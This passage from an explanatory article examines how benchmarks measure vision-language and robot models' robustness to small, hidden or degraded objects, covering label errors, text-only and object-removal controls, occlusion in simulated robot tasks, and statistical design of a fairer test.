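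Removing the two questions hardly changed the scores. Two of the models each scored 168 out of 191 (88.0 per cent) with them and 167 out of 189 (88.4 per cent) without them, although each was right on 11 questions that the other got wrong. Ambiguous questions matter more when scores are high. The best models in *VisualNeedle*'s comparison missed only five V\*Bench questions, so two bad questions could account for 40 per cent of their errors.

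Larger benchmarks with machine-written questions can contain many more mistakes. In *SAFIRE* (2026), a fire and smoke benchmark, people checked 2,800 multiple-choice questions and found errors in 12.9 per cent. Models scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on the corrected questions than on the whole benchmark, and their ranking stayed much the same. The two sets aren't identical, so easier questions may explain part of the rise.

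Selecting questions that models fail makes label errors more common in a benchmark. According to the subtitle of *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), such screens "enrich vision benchmarks for label errors". Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that a good model fails 97 of the 970 sound questions and 27 of the 30 faulty ones. In a "hard" benchmark made from these 124 failures, 22 per cent of the questions would have a wrong answer in the key, compared with 3 per cent in the original set.

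Faulty labels can also make a model look more robust than it is. A question with a wrong answer key usually counts as an error in both the clear and the hard view, so it adds nothing to the measured drop in accuracy. If a tenth of the questions are like this, a true drop of 20 points is measured as 18. Questions that are ambiguous only in the hard view make the model look less robust, because the errors they cause look like failures of vision.

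### Answers that survive when the object disappears

*VisualNeedle*'s text-only control measures the language prior, but models can also infer an answer from the rest of the picture. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested this with POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. For 149 questions whose correct answer was "yes", they blacked out either the object's pixels or the whole box around it. For 117 of these questions, they also used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, which made "no" the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers.

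| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| Molmo-7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | – |

The wording of the questions can't explain these answers. When Lan and colleagues replaced the whole photograph with a black image, accuracy on POPE fell to between 50 and 57 per cent, close to guessing. The models must have relied on the remaining scene or on the shape of the black area. A black area in the shape of a baseball glove still looks like a glove, which may be why covering objects with a plain box instead reduced the "yes" answers further.

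Answering "yes" can also be reasonable when the object is covered. If a black box hides a fielder's hand, a glove is a good guess for what is behind it, and people often make similar guesses. The replacements are a fairer test because the picture then contradicts a "yes". Models still said "yes" in 27 to 63 per cent of these cases, although they answered 94 to 98 per cent of ordinary POPE questions correctly, including those where the object was absent.

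These results show how a model can appear robust without recognising the object. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of "yes" answers fell by only 5 points after every pixel of the object was removed. A benchmark that covered half of each object and asked the same questions might record almost no loss, however little of the object the model could recognise. This problem is especially likely with small objects in typical settings, since a model can guess from a tennis court that there is a ball, which may cover only a few pixels. Testing the model on a version of each picture without the object would reveal the problem.

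The language prior is stronger in other benchmarks. On A-OKVQA, whose multiple-choice questions require outside knowledge, the same models scored 38 to 51 per cent when given a black picture, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options. *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* (2026) found a related weakness in several tests that let models search the web, where models could solve many of the questions using text searches alone.

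Offering "unknown" as an answer doesn't reliably solve the problem. Lan and colleagues found that most of the models almost never chose it, even when shown a black picture. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81 per cent of the time when noise made up three quarters of each pixel's value, but never for a completely black picture. How often it chose "unknown" seems to depend on how the picture looks, not only on how much information is left.

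### Small groups of people and crowded scenes

Researchers often judge a model against a human score that comes from very few people. O-Bench's human average comes from three volunteers. If three people scored 85, 90 and 94 per cent, their average would be about 90, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the population average would extend about 11 points either way. Asking each person more questions would make their individual scores more precise, but it wouldn't show how much other people vary.

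The choice of questions can also raise the human score. The *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which uses problems from primary schools, dropped 34 questions because its markers reached no majority answer or at least two declined to answer. This removes ambiguous questions but also some that people find too hard, so the apparent gap between a model and humans depends partly on this filter.

To support a claim about robustness, a test needs human scores on both the clear and the hard pictures. If a model loses 20 points when an object shrinks and people lose 18, most of the model's loss may come from missing information. If people lose nothing, the model has a weakness that they don't share. Human scores on the hard pictures alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

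Crowding is another problem, because small targets tend to have more objects around them. If someone photographs a wall of evenly filled shelves from twice as far away, each item covers a quarter of its former area and the picture includes four times as many items. The target is then both smaller and harder to find. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with labelled numbers showed that distractors reduce accuracy even when the target's size stays the same.

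For the same reason, a lower score on VisualProbe than on V\*Bench is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. He and colleagues note that VisualProbe's open-ended answers also make it harder. Researchers can control for clutter by keeping the number and position of the other objects fixed while they change the target.

### Do the results carry over to other kinds of damage?

Cameras also produce noisy, distorted and badly compressed images. ImageNet-C, a 2019 test for image classifiers, applies several kinds of damage at graded levels, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) adapts this approach to VLMs. It applies some changes at low, middle and high levels, while others, such as watermarks and borders, are either present or absent. Some questions depend heavily on the picture and others depend more on reasoning, which helps to show when a model falls back on its language prior.

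Its main finding is that VLMs are highly sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling (calculating a new grid of pixels from the old one). It links this weakness to the way encoders divide an image into patches, which fits the experiments in which moving a number across a patch border changed accuracy by about 10 points.

Damage that looks slight to a person can still remove detail a model needs. Shrinking a photograph to half its width and enlarging it again may make it look only a little soft, but digits 6 pixels tall then contain no more detail than digits 3 pixels tall, which Zhang and colleagues' models could barely read. A strong colour cast looks much worse but leaves the digits' strokes intact. The same resampling would do little harm to a digit that filled the picture, so a severity level chosen for the whole image doesn't describe the damage to a small target.

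Lan and colleagues' results also show that the amount of damage to a picture is a poor guide to how far the score falls, because the fall also depends on the kind of damage and the questions asked. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96 per cent with intact photographs, 81 with three quarters of each picture blacked out, and 60 when random noise made up three quarters of each pixel's value. On MME, a broader benchmark, it scored 81 per cent under both kinds of damage.

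An earlier study, *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), reports that VLMs are fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, presumably because their training images include such damage. It concentrates on noise, blur and snow, which affect models more. It also finds that damage to a model's visual information does not always affect its answers, which could make the model appear more robust than it is.

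### Robots that cannot see the target

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. *LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such models perform when something hides the target, using simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. A program placed an extra object between the camera and the target, then replayed a recorded demonstration and kept the scene only if the robot could still complete the task.

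This produced 2,000 tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when each model used only the main camera. The last three columns divide the occluded scenes by what was hidden: the object the robot had to handle, the place where it had to put something, or both.

| Model | Clear scenes | Occluded scenes | Object hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
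| UniVLA | 88.3 | 57.1 | 47.8 | 81.9 | 28.0 |
| π-0 | 89.3 | 49.3 | 40.8 | 70.8 | 25.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 77.9 | 16.6 |
| OpenVLA | 92.7 | 40.7 | 28.9 | 67.5 | 13.4 |
| π-0.5 | 90.0 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 67.9 | 9.7 |

UniVLA had the lowest success rate in clear scenes and the highest in occluded ones. OpenVLA-OFT led in clear scenes, but its success rate fell by 48 points in occluded ones. A test using only clear scenes would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model for a robot in a cluttered kitchen.

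Hiding the object did more harm than hiding the destination. Li and colleagues suggest that a robot needs to know an object's position precisely to grasp it but can often put it down slightly off target. The groups contain different tasks, though, so they may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

The extra object could have caused failures without hiding anything, for example by distracting the model. Li and colleagues didn't include scenes with the same object placed to one side, which would have measured this effect. But they provide evidence that hidden information matters. Removing a second camera on the robot's wrist lowered success by 2 to 8 points in clear scenes and by 22 to 46 points in occluded ones.

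Even with the wrist camera, their own model's success fell from 93 per cent in clear scenes to 74 per cent in occluded ones. The wrist camera may not always show the target, or the extra object may have interfered in another way. Without the wrist camera, the model generates a picture of what that camera would show and uses it to choose its movements. It then succeeded in 65.1 per cent of the occluded scenes, 8 points more than UniVLA, whose pretrained world model it builds on.

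LIBERO-Occ's severity levels don't match those of other benchmarks. "Light" means the quarter of scenes in each set of tasks in which the target is least hidden. This includes targets with up to 60 per cent of their area hidden in one set and up to 37 per cent in another, while O-Bench's highest level starts at 40 per cent. LIBERO-Occ's scenes are also all simulated, so the success rates may not apply to real robots.

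### Separating errors of sight from errors of planning

A robot or planning system can recognise everything and still fail, because it also has to decide what to do. *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) separated recognition failures from planning failures by giving parts of the job to ordinary software. Its problems show stacks of numbered blocks photographed from the front and the side, with some blocks hiding others. The task is to plan the moves that turn one arrangement into another.

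In the first set-up, the VLM did everything. In the second, it combined the two views into a formal description of the blocks, and planning software worked out the moves. In the third, it only described each photograph separately, while other software combined the descriptions and planned the moves. The table gives the percentage of successful plans. "Ambiguous depth" refers to scenes in which one photograph doesn't show which block another block is resting on.

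| Scene | Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole task | Gemini, combined description | Gemini, separate views | Gemma-4-31B, whole task | Gemma, combined description | Gemma, separate views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous depth | 73 | 71 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 97 |
| 6 blocks | 95 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 62 | 99 |
| 12 blocks | 81 | 95 | 100 | 56 | 20 | 86 |
| 20 blocks | 29 | 93 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| 40 blocks | 28 | 89 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
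| 100 blocks | 1 | 3 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 20 blocks, Gemini's success rate rose from 29 to 93 per cent when software did the planning, so most of its errors came from planning rather than sight. When depth was ambiguous, planning software didn't help, but software that combined the two views corrected every error. The two views differed on 31 per cent of the block placements, and one was always right. Gemma and a Qwen model chose correctly only 50 to 61 per cent of the time when they had to combine the views themselves.

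Gemma failed for a different reason in the largest scenes. With 100 blocks, 92.3 per cent of the relations it reported were correct, but it reported only 9.7 per cent of those that existed. Gemini reported 98.9 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that adding blocks reduces the number of pixels per block and makes the blocks' numbers harder to read. Gemma may therefore have left out blocks because they were too small, or because there were too many to list.

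The design of the problems made the task somewhat easier for the method that used separate views. The models received a complete list of the blocks, and the software's rules applied only to vertical stacks. In a kitchen there would be no such list or rules, so combining views would be harder.

The study also shows why a large fall in task success doesn't prove a large loss in recognition. A plan works only if the model has every relevant placement right. If a model places each of 20 blocks correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole scene right 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per block, it gets the whole scene right 36 per cent of the time, so a 4-point fall in recognition lowers task success by 46 points.

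### A test that could support a robustness claim

A better test would show the same object with the same question in every condition. Rendering scenes in three dimensions would let a researcher change the target while everything around it stays in place. For each object, the test would include these versions:

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clear view | Accuracy without any added difficulty |
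| Smaller object, fully visible | The effect of size |
| Full-size object, partly hidden | The effect of occlusion |
| Smaller object, partly hidden | Whether the two difficulties make each other worse |
| Full-size object with the occluder beside it (the sham) | The effect of adding another object |
| Scene without the object | What the surroundings give away |
| Question without a picture | The language prior |

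Testing several object sizes and occlusion rates would show where accuracy starts to fall. The researcher should report object size in visual tokens as well as pixels, and state the pixel budget, the size of the whole image and whether the model could zoom. A separate version with objects that are low-resolution but not small would isolate the effect of the sampling rate. For the smaller and partly hidden objects, the sham should use the same smaller size.

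Comparing the robustness of two models takes more test questions than comparing their accuracy. In a hypothetical test with 200 objects, hiding part of each object makes model A lose 30 right answers and gain 2, so its accuracy falls by 14 percentage points. Model B loses 22 and gains 2, so its accuracy falls by 10 points. Each fall has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the 4-point difference between them has a margin of about 7 if the models' changes are unrelated. A researcher would need about 600 objects to reduce that margin to 4 points, and about 1,200 to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

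Failing to detect a fall in accuracy is not evidence of robustness. If a model tested on 200 objects loses 8 right answers and gains 4, its accuracy falls by 2 points, with an interval from a gain of 1.4 to a loss of 5.4. The fall could be due to chance, but the true loss could also be 5 points. To claim that a model loses less than 3 points, a researcher should set that limit before the test and show that the whole interval lies below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits of this kind and a "null test" that compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions. If the null test finds a difference, something other than the objects is changing the scores.

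The researcher should also repeat part of the test with real photographs, moving the camera to change how large the object appears and partly hiding the object behind another one. If accuracy falls by clearly different amounts than it did in the rendered scenes, the original result applies only to rendered images.
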